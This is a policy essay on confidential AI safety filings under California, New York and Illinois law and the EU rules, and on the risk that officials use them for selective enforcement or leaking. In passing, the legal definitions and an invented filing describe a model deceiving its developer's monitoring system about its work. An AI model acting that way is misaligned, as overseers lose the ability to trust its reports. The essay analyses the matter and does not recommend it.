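# Selective Enforcement and Strategic Leaking of AI Developers' Confidential Safety Filings

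## What developers report in confidence, and who can read it

Since 2025, several governments have begun to require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to report dangerous failures to officials, along with internal assessments that suggest a model could do great harm. The public sees little of this material. Some people worry that a government holding a written record of each company's lapses could sue the companies that criticise it and spare those that do not, or could leak a damaging page to a journalist, or merely hint that it might. How seriously to take this worry depends first on what the filings contain, which office holds them, who else may read them and what the holder can do to the company that wrote them.

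A *developer* here is a company that trains such models and is subject to a safety reporting law. A *confidential filing* is a safety report that the developer gives to officials and that a law or agreement keeps from the public.

### The three state laws

In the United States, the duties come from state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, but criticized it in a memorandum for imposing broad duties without enough specificity. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments moved New York's law close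 to California's. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three laws as versions of one template.

The template applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. Smaller ones must still report incidents, but under the acts only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to file a report.

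Developers owe two main kinds of confidential filing. One is a report of a *critical safety incident*, the term for an event that a reporting law obliges a developer to disclose to officials. Each law has its own list, though the three states chose the same one:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces), and death or injury results;
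- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

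Three of the four entries require that harm has already happened. If a developer's weights are stolen and it recovers them before anyone is hurt, it has nothing to report under this heading. The form is short and covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Files of incident reports will probably contain little information.

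The other filing is likely to contain more. Large developers must send, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, which means running a model inside the company, often before the public knows it exists. This requirement applies even if no one has been harmed. Any *unmet risk threshold* would appear in this summary. The term means a safety standard, set by law or by the developer's own published framework, that a model or its safeguards do not meet.

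The table sets the three state laws beside the European Union's rules.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one occurred | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
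| Risk assessments | Summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | Full model report by the time of release, under the Code |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office inside the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also to the Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
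| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, summaries, employee reports | Incident reports, summaries | Incident reports, summaries, unredacted audits, employee reports | No flat exemption; officials owe a duty of confidentiality |
| Onward sharing | Incident and employee reports, to the Legislature, Governor, federal government or state agencies | Incident reports and summaries, to other governmental entities | Incident reports, to the General Assembly, Governor, federal government or state agencies | National authorities; some foreign regulators |
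| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

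The codified text, the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, puts the New York office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and has it report to that department's superintendent. California and Illinois both chose emergency-management agencies instead.

### Who else may read a filing

*Onward sharing* is the passing of a filing from the office that received it to other officials or legislators. The three laws differ on this more than their common template would suggest. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. They may do the same with reports from employees who work on these risks and believe that their company is breaking the law or endangering the public. Before sending either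 kind of report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause does not mention the quarterly summaries. That omission does not prohibit sharing them, but the office must also restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, so an official who wanted to send one to the Governor would have to find authority elsewhere.

New York's clause is looser than California's. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office may send both incident reports and summaries to other governmental entities, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. It "may consider" the risks that California's officials must weigh. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the office can also make rules that require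 further reporting, including on what happened after an incident.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's wording on sharing, but it sends every incident report directly to the Attorney General, who is also the only official who can sue over it. In California and New York, the office that receives the reports is under the Governor, while the Attorney General is elected separately. A politically motivated case there would need the two to cooperate, or at least the receiving office to pass the file to the Attorney General. This provides some protection, though only a modest amount where the statute encourages such sharing, as New York's does.

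An exemption from public-records law also protects filings less than the word "confidential" suggests, because it only lets the office refuse a request from a newspaper or a citizen. The duty to limit access to the internal-use summaries goes further, but the penalties in all three acts apply to developers. None of the acts sets a penalty for an official who discloses a filing, though other statutes may. Under New York's act, a report remains exempt from the state's records law after the office passes it to another governmental body. A copy held by a federal agency, however, would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exceptions.

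The New York and Illinois exemptions also contain drafting errors. New York's exemption for risk assessments refers to section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The insurance publisher IRMI's restatement of the law has the same cross-reference. Illinois exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but its whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably apply both exemptions as intended, but a requester's lawyer might still use the errors to argue that the exemptions don't apply.

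Much of what developers know about their models is already public, which limits what a leak could add. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, with redactions where trade secrets or security require them. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit, and the developer must publish a redacted copy that describes any material departure from its duties under the transparency section. The information that remains secret mostly concerns incidents and models still inside the company.

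California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. But so few companies are above the computing threshold that an informed reader may be able to guess which one an anonymised incident involved.

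### The European rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail, and signing it is voluntary and one accepted way to show compliance. Signatories must make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harms to health, rights, property or the environment.

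Developers also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model reaches the market. This report is fuller than the American summaries, and the EU can also impose a larger fine. However, Article 78 places the duty of confidentiality on the officials themselves, while the American acts mostly rely on an exemption from disclosure. The same article lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

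### The federal government

No federal statute yet requires the same reports, but the federal government has a voluntary channel. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft, which President Trump declined to sign, had allowed 90 days. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the signed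 order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must be consulted in the process.

The order disclaims any licensing or preclearance regime. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* stresses that developers still control when they release a model, and that the arrangement builds on existing voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order calls for "appropriate" protection of intellectual property and for nondisclosure requirements, but Davis Wright Tremaine observed in June that the actual protections were still to come, and questioned whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A classified threshold makes such pressure harder to detect, because officials can change which models are covered without public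 notice.

A developer that takes part in the voluntary channel gives officials a model so they can test what it can do. Unlike the state filings, this does not include a statement of the developer's own breaches, and a bad test result is not a violation because the framework imposes no obligations. Federal officials who want a record of violations are more likely to get it from the states, because California and Illinois name the federal government as a permitted recipient and New York's phrase "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include it.

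A federal reporting law could change this. Pending proposals include the FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under all three state laws, the state office can designate a federal law that is at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting, and a developer can then comply with that law instead. In California and Illinois, the federal law need not require that the state receive any reports. New York must receive a copy of each incident report at the same time as the federal authorities. A qualifying federal law would thus move the main file to Washington, quite possibly to the Commerce Department, which already runs the testing centre, while New York would hold a second file.

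### Why legislators chose secrecy

California's constitution requires findings whenever a law narrows access to official records, so the state had to give its reason for keeping the reports confidential. The one-sentence finding in SB 53 is that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is credible, because a description of how a model evaded its monitoring, or of how a thief reached the weights, is useful to other attackers until the developer fixes the flaw.

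Trade secrets are the most common reason for keeping business filings confidential. They appear in the provisions on redaction and onward sharing, but not in that finding. A competitor who read an assessment of an unreleased model would learn what the model can do and roughly how far along the developer is.

The remaining argument for confidentiality, which does not appear in the statute, is that it makes developers more frank. A company that expects journalists to read its quarterly summary will have lawyers write it, and the office will learn less. This argument is stronger for the summaries, where the developer chooses what to stress, than for a four-item incident form. It also depends on developers trusting the officials who read the filings. If companies come to expect officials to use the filings against them, keeping the filings from the public will not make companies much more candid.

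### One filing, line by line

In this invented example of what such a file might contain, a large developer named Larkfield sends the following quarterly summary to the New York office on 31 March 2027. The marks in the table concern only the RAISE Act.

| | What Larkfield writes | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "From January to March we used an unreleased model, L-5, for our own engineering work." | Neither | Internal use is legal, and is the reason the summary exists. |
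| 2 | "On 14 January L-5 reached the cyberattack threshold in our published framework." | Lawful but embarrassing | Developers must define thresholds and test against them. The act does not forbid a model to cross one. |
| 3 | "The framework requires human approval of long tasks from that point. We switched approval on 26 days later." | Possible violation | A developer must comply with its own framework. |
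| 4 | "On 2 February L-5 gave our monitoring system a false account of its work. We judged that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and filed no incident report." | Possible violation | An official who judged otherwise could call it a missed 72-hour report. |
| 5 | "On 5 February we announced that every safeguard in our framework was in place." | Possible violation | The act bans materially misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and in good faith. |
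| 6 | "In March a contractor copied part of the weights without permission. We recovered them. Nobody was hurt." | Lawful but embarrassing | Without death or injury this is not a critical safety incident. |
| 7 | "Two members of our safety team asked us to stop using L-5. We declined." | Lawful but embarrassing | It would be a violation only if the framework gave them a veto. |
| 8 | "We will send the next summary by 30 June." | Neither | Routine. |

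Lines 2 and 3 together describe an unmet risk threshold, because Larkfield's safeguards fell short of its own standard for 26 days. One drawback of laws that enforce each company's own framework is that a developer that had set a weaker standard would have had less to report.

If the Attorney General proved all three possible violations, and a court counted them as Larkfield's first, second and third, the maximum fine would be $7 million in total. That is at most 1.4% of annual revenue for a company that by definition earns more than $500 million a year. In California, the same lines would cost no more than $3 million. The fines alone are unlikely to worry a large developer, although a public lawsuit accusing it of misleading people about safety might.

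None of the three violations is certain, either. Line 3 depends on the exact wording of the framework's promise, line 4 on a judgement about risk, and line 5 on what Larkfield's managers knew on the day. The Attorney General may sue over all, some, or none of them. This legal freedom to choose which violations to pursue is called *enforcement discretion*. Every enforcement office has it, if only because its staff is limited.

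Suppose a rival files a summary with the same lines 3, 4 and 5, but the Attorney General sues only Larkfield. Larkfield's chief executive has attacked the Governor's AI policy on television, and the rival's has praised it. If the Attorney General sued because of the television appearance, this is *selective enforcement*, which means pursuing some violators and sparing others in the same position for reasons unrelated to the violation. But the choice is ordinary discretion if the reason was that Larkfield's delay lasted 26 days and the rival's two, because the companies were then not in the same position. Larkfield would struggle to tell which reason applied, because the rival's filing is confidential too.

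Lines 2, 6 and 7 give the Attorney General nothing to take to court, but they would bring Larkfield bad press if they got out. An official who passes line 7 to a reporter because Larkfield has opposed a bill is engaged in *strategic leaking*, which means releasing confidential information, or threatening to, in order to reward, punish or pressure someone. A threat can be enough to pressure the company. An aide might telephone Larkfield, mention that several people in the building have read the March summary, and ask whether the company still plans to testify on Thursday. That call would be *informal coercion*, the use of threats or hints of official action to pressure someone without a formal order. It would leave little for a judge to review. Larkfield's main recourse would be a *retaliation claim*, a lawsuit alleging that the government punished it for protected speech.

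The example has one company with three possible violations. If the frameworks are detailed and the deadlines short, nearly every developer may have something like line 3 on file in any given quarter, and most will hear nothing about it from officials. This is *suspended punishment* if officials leave these developers alone only while they stay in favour.

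## How a file of violations could become leverage: the theory

Larkfield's summary gives officials power over what the company says in public only if five things are true:

1. Larkfield has so many duties that it will probably breach one of them.
2. Its own filings record the breach.
3. Officials are free to act on the record or to leave it alone.
4. Larkfield comes to believe that their choice depends on how it behaves towards the government.
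5. It adjusts its behaviour, although nobody has threatened it.

A file of violations can become leverage without any official planning it. An Attorney General who ignores a 26-day lapse because her lawyers are busy has done nothing wrong, but she or her successor can still pursue the lapse later if Larkfield becomes a nuisance.

### The odds of a breach

A safety framework is a long list of promises about which tests to run, how often, who signs off, and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer has made 40 such commitments, and that each carries a 5% chance in any year of a lapse that an official could arguably call a breach. If the lapses are independent of one another, the chance of a year with none is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one is then

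1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. The average would be two lapses a year, and the chance of three clean years in a row would be about 0.2%. Selective enforcement also requires several violators to choose between, and the same assumptions supply them. Among five developers with these odds, more than four on average would have an arguable breach each year.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If each of the 40 commitments has a 1% chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse falls to 33%. With ten commitments at 5% each, it is 40%. The result depends just as heavily on the assumption that lapses are independent, and a company that rushes a launch tends to miss several deadlines at once. If the 40 commitments fell into eight groups of five that always failed together, and each group had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of any breach would be 34%.

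A developer that fears how officials might use its file can also write a vaguer framework. This would give officials less leverage over the company but make the framework less useful for safety.

Even a likely breach might not appear in the file, because a careful lawyer would leave out much of what Larkfield included. Omitting too much could make the summary misleading, but the companies that write the fullest summaries would give officials the most information to use against them. Without the filing, an official would need an informant, an investigation or a subpoena to learn the same facts.

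### How a company learns to keep quiet

Larkfield cannot read its rivals' filings, so it has to guess how officials choose their targets from the lawsuits and news stories it can see. A second invented example shows how quickly that guess could change. Larkfield starts with a 10% suspicion that the Attorney General picks targets for political reasons. Five developers have similar lapses, and only one is a loud critic of the government. The Attorney General sues the critic. A neutral official choosing at random would do so one time in five, while a political official would do so every time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, Larkfield's suspicion should rise to about 36%. If the same thing happened again, it should rise to about 74%.

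The Attorney General may have been innocent on both occasions. Companies change their behaviour according to how they believe officials choose which violations to pursue, and that belief can be wrong in either direction. An official gains no obedience from a bias that nobody notices, and companies that wrongly suspect bias may keep quiet without the official knowing.

Ambiguity can even help the official, because people who do not know what will be punished have reason to be especially cautious. In *A Game with Unknown Rules*, Trudolyubov (2018) wrote that the previous year's prosecutions of the theatre director Kirill Serebrennikov and the former economics minister Alexei Ulyukayev made a deep impression on Russia's elites and shaped their strategies, although nobody could say for certain what the cases meant.

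Whether Larkfield speaks out then depends on what it stands to lose. Let *V* be the value to the company of criticising the government, and *L* its loss if officials act on the file. Let *q*₁ be the chance that they act if it criticises them, and *q*₀ the chance if it stays quiet. Speaking is worth *V* − *q*₁*L* to the company, and silence is worth −*q*₀*L*. The company therefore does better to stay silent when

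(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *L* > *V*.

Only the difference between the two chances matters. An Attorney General who sues every violator has a high *q*₁ and an equally high *q*₀, so she puts no pressure on speech. The table shows how much pressure different losses create when criticism raises the chance of official action by ten percentage points or by one. The figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| What officials might do | Loss (*L*) | Weight if *q*₁ − *q*₀ = 0.1 | Weight if *q*₁ − *q*₀ = 0.01 |
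|---|---|---|---|
| Seek one $1 million fine | $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Seek the maximum for Larkfield's three New York violations | $7 million | $700,000 | $70,000 |
| Leak a damaging page | $500 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Impose a European fine of 3% on turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | $6 million |

A large developer deciding whether to oppose a bill would hardly notice $100,000, but it would notice $50 million. Most of the pressure under the American acts would therefore have to come from bad publicity. In Europe, the fine alone could be enough. The $500 million estimate for the cost of a leak is the most doubtful figure. It isn't absurd, since it is only 0.1% of the value of a company worth $500 billion, but a leak that confirmed what people already suspected would cost far less.

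Larkfield may also gain little from speaking. If its testimony defeats a bad bill, every developer benefits, but Larkfield alone risks annoying the Governor. Even a modest threat might therefore keep it from testifying. Nobody outside would notice, since companies decline to testify for many reasons.

### Suspended punishment in Russia, blackmail in Ukraine

The idea that governments can rule through violations they choose to ignore comes largely from studies of the former Soviet Union. Alena Ledeneva, a scholar of informal practices in Russia, called it *suspended punishment*. In her account, Russians get by through informal practices because the formal rules are incoherent and often conflict with what other people expect of them, so almost everyone is guilty of something. In a piece that Montrose Associates (2007) published, she listed among these practices *krugovaia poruka*, which she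 described as collusion that makes everyone guilty.

Officials in such a system have little reason to make the rules easier to follow. According to openDemocracy's *Switch on, switch off*, a Russian agency's real task is to create "a bargaining space" around infringements, and it has no interest in reducing their number. If an American safety office came to value its files for the same reason, it would want frameworks with many detailed promises and short deadlines. An office that cared only about safety might want the same things, so an outsider would struggle to tell the two offices apart.

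Keith Darden, a political scientist, described a more deliberate version in Ukraine, drawing on tapes that a bodyguard secretly recorded in the office of Leonid Kuchma, the country's president until 2005, and smuggled abroad. The tapes showed that Kuchma's administration collected evidence of its own officials' corruption and then left most of them alone. Prosecutions seem to have been rare and aimed at people who disobeyed. In *The Integrity of Corrupt States*, Darden (2008) combined a close study of Ukraine with an analysis of 132 countries. He concluded that corruption can strengthen a state's chain of command when leaders track it and permit it in exchange for compliance, because the graft rewards officials who obey and gives leaders grounds to prosecute those who don't. The practice has Soviet roots. A Harvard historian told Darden that the KGB's archives in Lithuania were full of reports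 of illegal activity that the authorities had never acted on.

The Ukrainian scholar Mykola Riabchuk described the mechanism in a 2004 lecture that drew on Darden and that the Ethiopian commentator Yilma Bekele quotes at length. Leaders tolerate or encourage lawbreaking while their tax inspectors, police and secret police keep watch and build up files. When the leaders want something from someone, an official shows that person the file and takes payment "not in cash but in obedience". If the person still refuses, the file becomes public (strategic leaking) and the inspectors arrive to act on it (selective enforcement).

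*Selective Law Enforcement in Russian Politics 2007-2011* (Bækken, 2013) argues that two of these parts are unnecessary. From interviews with activists, journalists and others in more than a dozen places, Bækken concluded that officials do not need a system of surveillance, because unclear or overly burdensome laws already put everyone at risk. They also do not need to make threats as bluntly as Kuchma did. "They don't sign anything," one journalist told him. Political signals are enough where people already expect officials to use the law politically.

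Bækken had some experience of this himself in 2011, when two men collected him from his hotel in Russia and the migration service cancelled his visa, saying his internship did not cover independent research. He told two Norwegian colleagues, both studying for doctorates in law. One asked why he had been stupid enough to travel on the wrong visa. The other said that nobody in Russia observed those rules, so the real reason had to be his interviews. Both may have been right. The difficulty with selective enforcement anywhere is that the breach is usually real, which gives the official a respectable answer to anyone who asks.

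Confidential safety filings, like these systems, produce a file that officials could use as leverage. Kuchma needed a secret police to compile his, whereas a developer writes its own and submits it every quarter. The other differences mostly favour the developer. Kuchma's targets faced prison, many owed him their jobs, and he controlled nearly every agency that could have protected them. Even after he left office, people could not rely on Ukraine's courts for protection. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine* relayed a claim by Ukrainian experts that prosecutors dropped charges against a relative of the Supreme Court's chairman in exchange for the chairman's decision not to seek re-election.

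Two conclusions from Riabchuk's lecture apply here better than its details do: tougher laws make selective enforcement more powerful where the rule of law is absent, and the cure is to divide the leader's powers among other institutions. It therefore helps that the Attorneys General in California and New York do not run the offices that receive the filings. Barsukova and Ledeneva (2018), in *Concluding remarks to Volume 2*, note that informal practices exist in all countries, so the independence of courts and the freedom of the press are matters of degree too. Independent courts and a free press make the Ukrainian pattern harder to reproduce in full, but a mild version, in which companies are a little more polite than they would otherwise be, would take much less to produce.

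### Why governments put up with leaks

The work on Russia and Ukraine is mostly about prosecution. The most useful theory of leaking is American. Pozen (2013), a law professor at Columbia, asked in *The Leaky Leviathan* why the federal government rarely punishes leaks of classified information when it condemns them so loudly. The government brought roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the press in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under President Obama. Internal discipline seems to have been almost as rare. When Pozen requested records of it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found none.

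The standard explanation for lax enforcement is that leakers are hard to catch and awkward to prosecute. Pozen thought this inadequate, partly because agencies also neglect the easier and quieter penalties that any employer can impose. He argued that senior officials benefit from lax enforcement. A White House often wants to put secret information in the newspapers without officially acknowledging it, a practice known as planting. If the government prosecuted every unauthorised leaker, readers would conclude that any unpunished leak had been planted. Tolerating unauthorised leaks keeps the origin of planted ones uncertain. Pozen added that many disclosures come from officials who were neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden to make them.

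The same uncertainty would help an official who gave a reporter Larkfield's seventh line, about the safety team that asked the company to stop using its model. Nobody could show that the Governor had approved the leak, and perhaps the Governor had only complained about Larkfield in front of an aide. If the states resemble the federal government, the risk of punishment would also be low.

Pozen studied national security leaks, however, and said only that some of his arguments might carry over to other kinds of leak and to lower levels of government. The plants he describes are mostly meant to explain or defend a policy, not to punish a private company. Readers can often work out who leaked a story by asking whom it helps. A leaker is also easier to identify when only a handful of state employees may read a summary than when thousands of people share a secret. The official's best cover might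 be that Larkfield's safety team also knows about the seventh line and has a grievance.

### Who has applied the argument to AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating advanced AI, called for reporting requirements that would let regulators see how companies develop their models. It also considered giving a supervisory authority the power to identify and penalise developers that fall short of safety standards, and it warned of both overregulation and moving too slowly. A regulator that could require reports from developers and penalise them would have a file on them and some freedom over what to do with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discussed chips that could report how their owners use them, and noted in passing that such systems would need limits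 on how outsiders obtain information and act on it.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, came much closer to the leverage argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He was writing about SB 1047, a California bill that preceded SB 53 and never became law. It would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certifications from developers. Ball asked what the division's staff would do all day if no catastrophe came. He then imagined parents using AI to teach their children at home, which alarms teachers' unions. The unions press legislators, who control the division's budget and press it to act. The division has no authority over schooling, but it does hold the certifications, so an official asks whether the AI's developer could really give the "reasonable" assurance that the bill demanded. The division sends a stern letter, then perhaps a subpoena, and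 then perhaps sues. Grateful legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

This is selective enforcement through a safety filing. An official who had accepted a document rereads it for a reason unrelated to safety. The vagueness of the legal standard largely makes this possible, as it does in Bækken's account of Russia. But Ball's developer is in trouble because of what its product does to a powerful interest group, and would be even if its executives had never spoken about politics. The division he describes acts openly, through letters and lawsuits, so leaks play no part. He also doesn't describe a company that censors itself in advance.

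One reader commented on the essay that politicians under the same pressure would act even if no agency existed, and that a law written during a scandal would probably be broader and worse. This is a fair objection to treating the filings as the cause of the trouble. In Ball's story, the filings give the unions a convenient way to act, but the unions already had the motive and the influence.

It is unclear whether anyone has published the whole argument about confidential safety filings, from a company's likely breach to its silence. The idea of an official with a filing and a political motive comes from Ball, the self-censorship from the work on Russia, the deliberate stockpiling of files from Darden, and the deniable leak from Pozen. Each part has some support in its original setting, but that is weaker than evidence that the parts work together in an American state government.

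### Why a threat to leak may fail

The official loses the leverage a secret gives him once he leaks it. After the story of Larkfield's safety team is in the newspapers, he has nothing left to threaten on that subject and has made an enemy. Two features of the reporting laws weaken this objection. A new summary arrives every three months, so he keeps getting new secrets. And a leak against one developer may frighten the other four, who know what is in their own files.

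Economists have found a more basic problem, which Nalepa and Sonin (2020), in *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, call the "blackmail paradox". (*Kompromat* is the Russian word for compromising material.) In their simplest game, the victim first decides whether to make a concession, and the blackmailer then decides whether to release the secret. If releasing it would hurt the blackmailer, he will keep it secret whatever the victim has done, so the victim can safely refuse. If he would gain by releasing it, he will do so even after a concession, so a concession would not protect the victim. The victim therefore refuses in both cases, however damaging the secret is.

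Repeated dealings do not easily make blackmail work. Nalepa and Sonin cite a proof by Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier that a blackmailer gains nothing from a threat that would leave him worse off if he carried it out, even if the two sides deal with each other forever. Sonin and Michael Schwarz found a way for a blackmailer to succeed, but he has to punish at random from time to time. Their result also relies heavily on the relationship never ending, and governors and their aides leave office.

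The paradox disappears if the blackmailer gains from leaking only when the victim refuses. In Nalepa and Sonin's full model, the blackmailer is a former secret policeman and the victim is an elected politician who once informed for the police. Exposure leads to a new election, which may bring in someone closer to the blackmailer's views. The blackmailer therefore gains by exposing a politician who defies him, but has no reason to expose one who gives him the policy he wants.

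Larkfield cannot be voted out, but a similar condition can hold for a short time. Suppose its chief executive is to testify against the Governor's bill on Thursday. A story on Wednesday about the safety team she ignored would damage her testimony. If she cancels, leaking the same story would gain the Governor's aide nothing and still put his job at risk. His threat is credible as long as the benefit of discrediting her exceeds the risk to him. A leak threat is therefore more plausible in a particular fight than as a way to keep a company obedient for years.

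The official also cannot prove he will stop. The office keeps the summary whether or not Larkfield testifies, other agencies may have copies, and a successor will inherit the file. In the formula, this raises *q*₀, the chance that officials act against a company that has stayed quiet. Suppose Larkfield first put that chance at 5%, against 15% if it spoke out. Speaking out would then add $50 million to its expected loss from a $500 million leak. If it now thinks silence carries a 14% risk, speaking out adds only $5 million. A company that expects to be punished either way has little reason to stay quiet. Suspended punishment is less vulnerable to this problem than an outright bargain, because years of being left alone can persuade a company that silence works without anyone promising it.

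Larkfield could also publish first. In Nalepa and Sonin's model, blackmail becomes impossible once the government releases all the files, and a developer can do the same with its own secret, choosing the day and the wording. That would work quite well for the seventh line, where the only danger was embarrassment. It would work badly for the late safeguard in the third line, because regulators and private plaintiffs elsewhere could use the announcement as an admission. A developer also can't safely describe a security flaw it has not yet fixed. Larkfield's other defence is to sue, but it would have to show why the official acted, which is seldom easy.

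Officials may have their own reasons to prefer confidentiality. Nalepa and Sonin found that an incumbent with nothing to hide may still keep the old police files closed, because an opponent whom voters suspect is easier to defeat than one whom the files have cleared. By the same reasoning, a hint that Larkfield's filings contain something worrying could be more useful to an official than the filings themselves, which might be unremarkable. If so, Larkfield could answer the hint by publishing the relevant page.

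Exposure would hurt the official as well. Darden's evidence exists because Kuchma spoke openly in front of a hidden recorder, and an aide who calls Larkfield about Thursday's testimony also risks being recorded. The political scientist Rasma Karklins, whom Nalepa and Sonin quote, thought that compromising material often deters both sides because each holds some on the other. A recording of the aide's call would give Larkfield such material. This objection is stronger against an explicit threat than a subtle one. An aide who says nothing and sends a page to a reporter leaves no such evidence, and Pozen's figures suggest that he would probably keep his job.

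The objection that most weakens the argument is that officials may not need the file. A government that buys a developer's products, grants it permits or controls its exports can hurt it without mentioning safety. If an official could cancel a contract worth $2 billion, and criticism raised the chance of cancellation by ten percentage points, the company would expect to lose $200 million from the contract alone, four times as much as from the leak. The filing would add to the pressure, but the company would probably have gone quiet already. Officials have different powers, however, so the file could matter a good deal to a state that buys little from developers and issues few of the permits they need. It could also help an official who has a stronger way to apply pressure but no presentable reason to use it, because an unmet risk threshold, described in the developer's own words, would sound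 like a good reason.

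## What the law permits and forbids officials to do

American officials may choose which violations to pursue, but they may not punish a company for what it says. These two rules conflict when a company that has criticised the government has also broken the law. Courts have addressed this conflict mostly in criminal cases, and their rulings apply only roughly to a developer facing a civil fine.

### When officials leave a violation alone

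The leading case on inaction is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners awaiting lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states that planned to execute people with drugs it had approved only as medicines, and the agency refused. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, whether the enforcement would have been civil or criminal. It thought judges poorly placed to second-guess how an agency weighs its chance of winning, its other priorities and its budget. The presumption also covers safety regulators. In a later brief, the Justice Department defended a ruling that applied it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

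Legislators can remove officials' freedom to choose whether to enforce a law. The Supreme Court contrasted the drug laws with a labour statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over a union election if he finds probable cause of a violation. A similar clause in an AI safety law would give an Attorney General much less room to bargain over enforcement. The three state acts contain no such clause.

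The Court also left open what should happen when a refusal to enforce violates the Constitution. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, added that judges could still review a refusal obtained through bribery. Sparing a developer because its chief executive praised the Governor seems closer to bribery than to declining a case for lack of staff. But the spared developer has no reason to complain, and Larkfield would struggle to bring a challenge because the Supreme Court has "severely limited" who may contest government inaction, according to *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025). *Chaney* interprets a federal statute, while state Attorneys General answer to state law, which generally gives them similar latitude.

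### Proving that officials chose for political reasons

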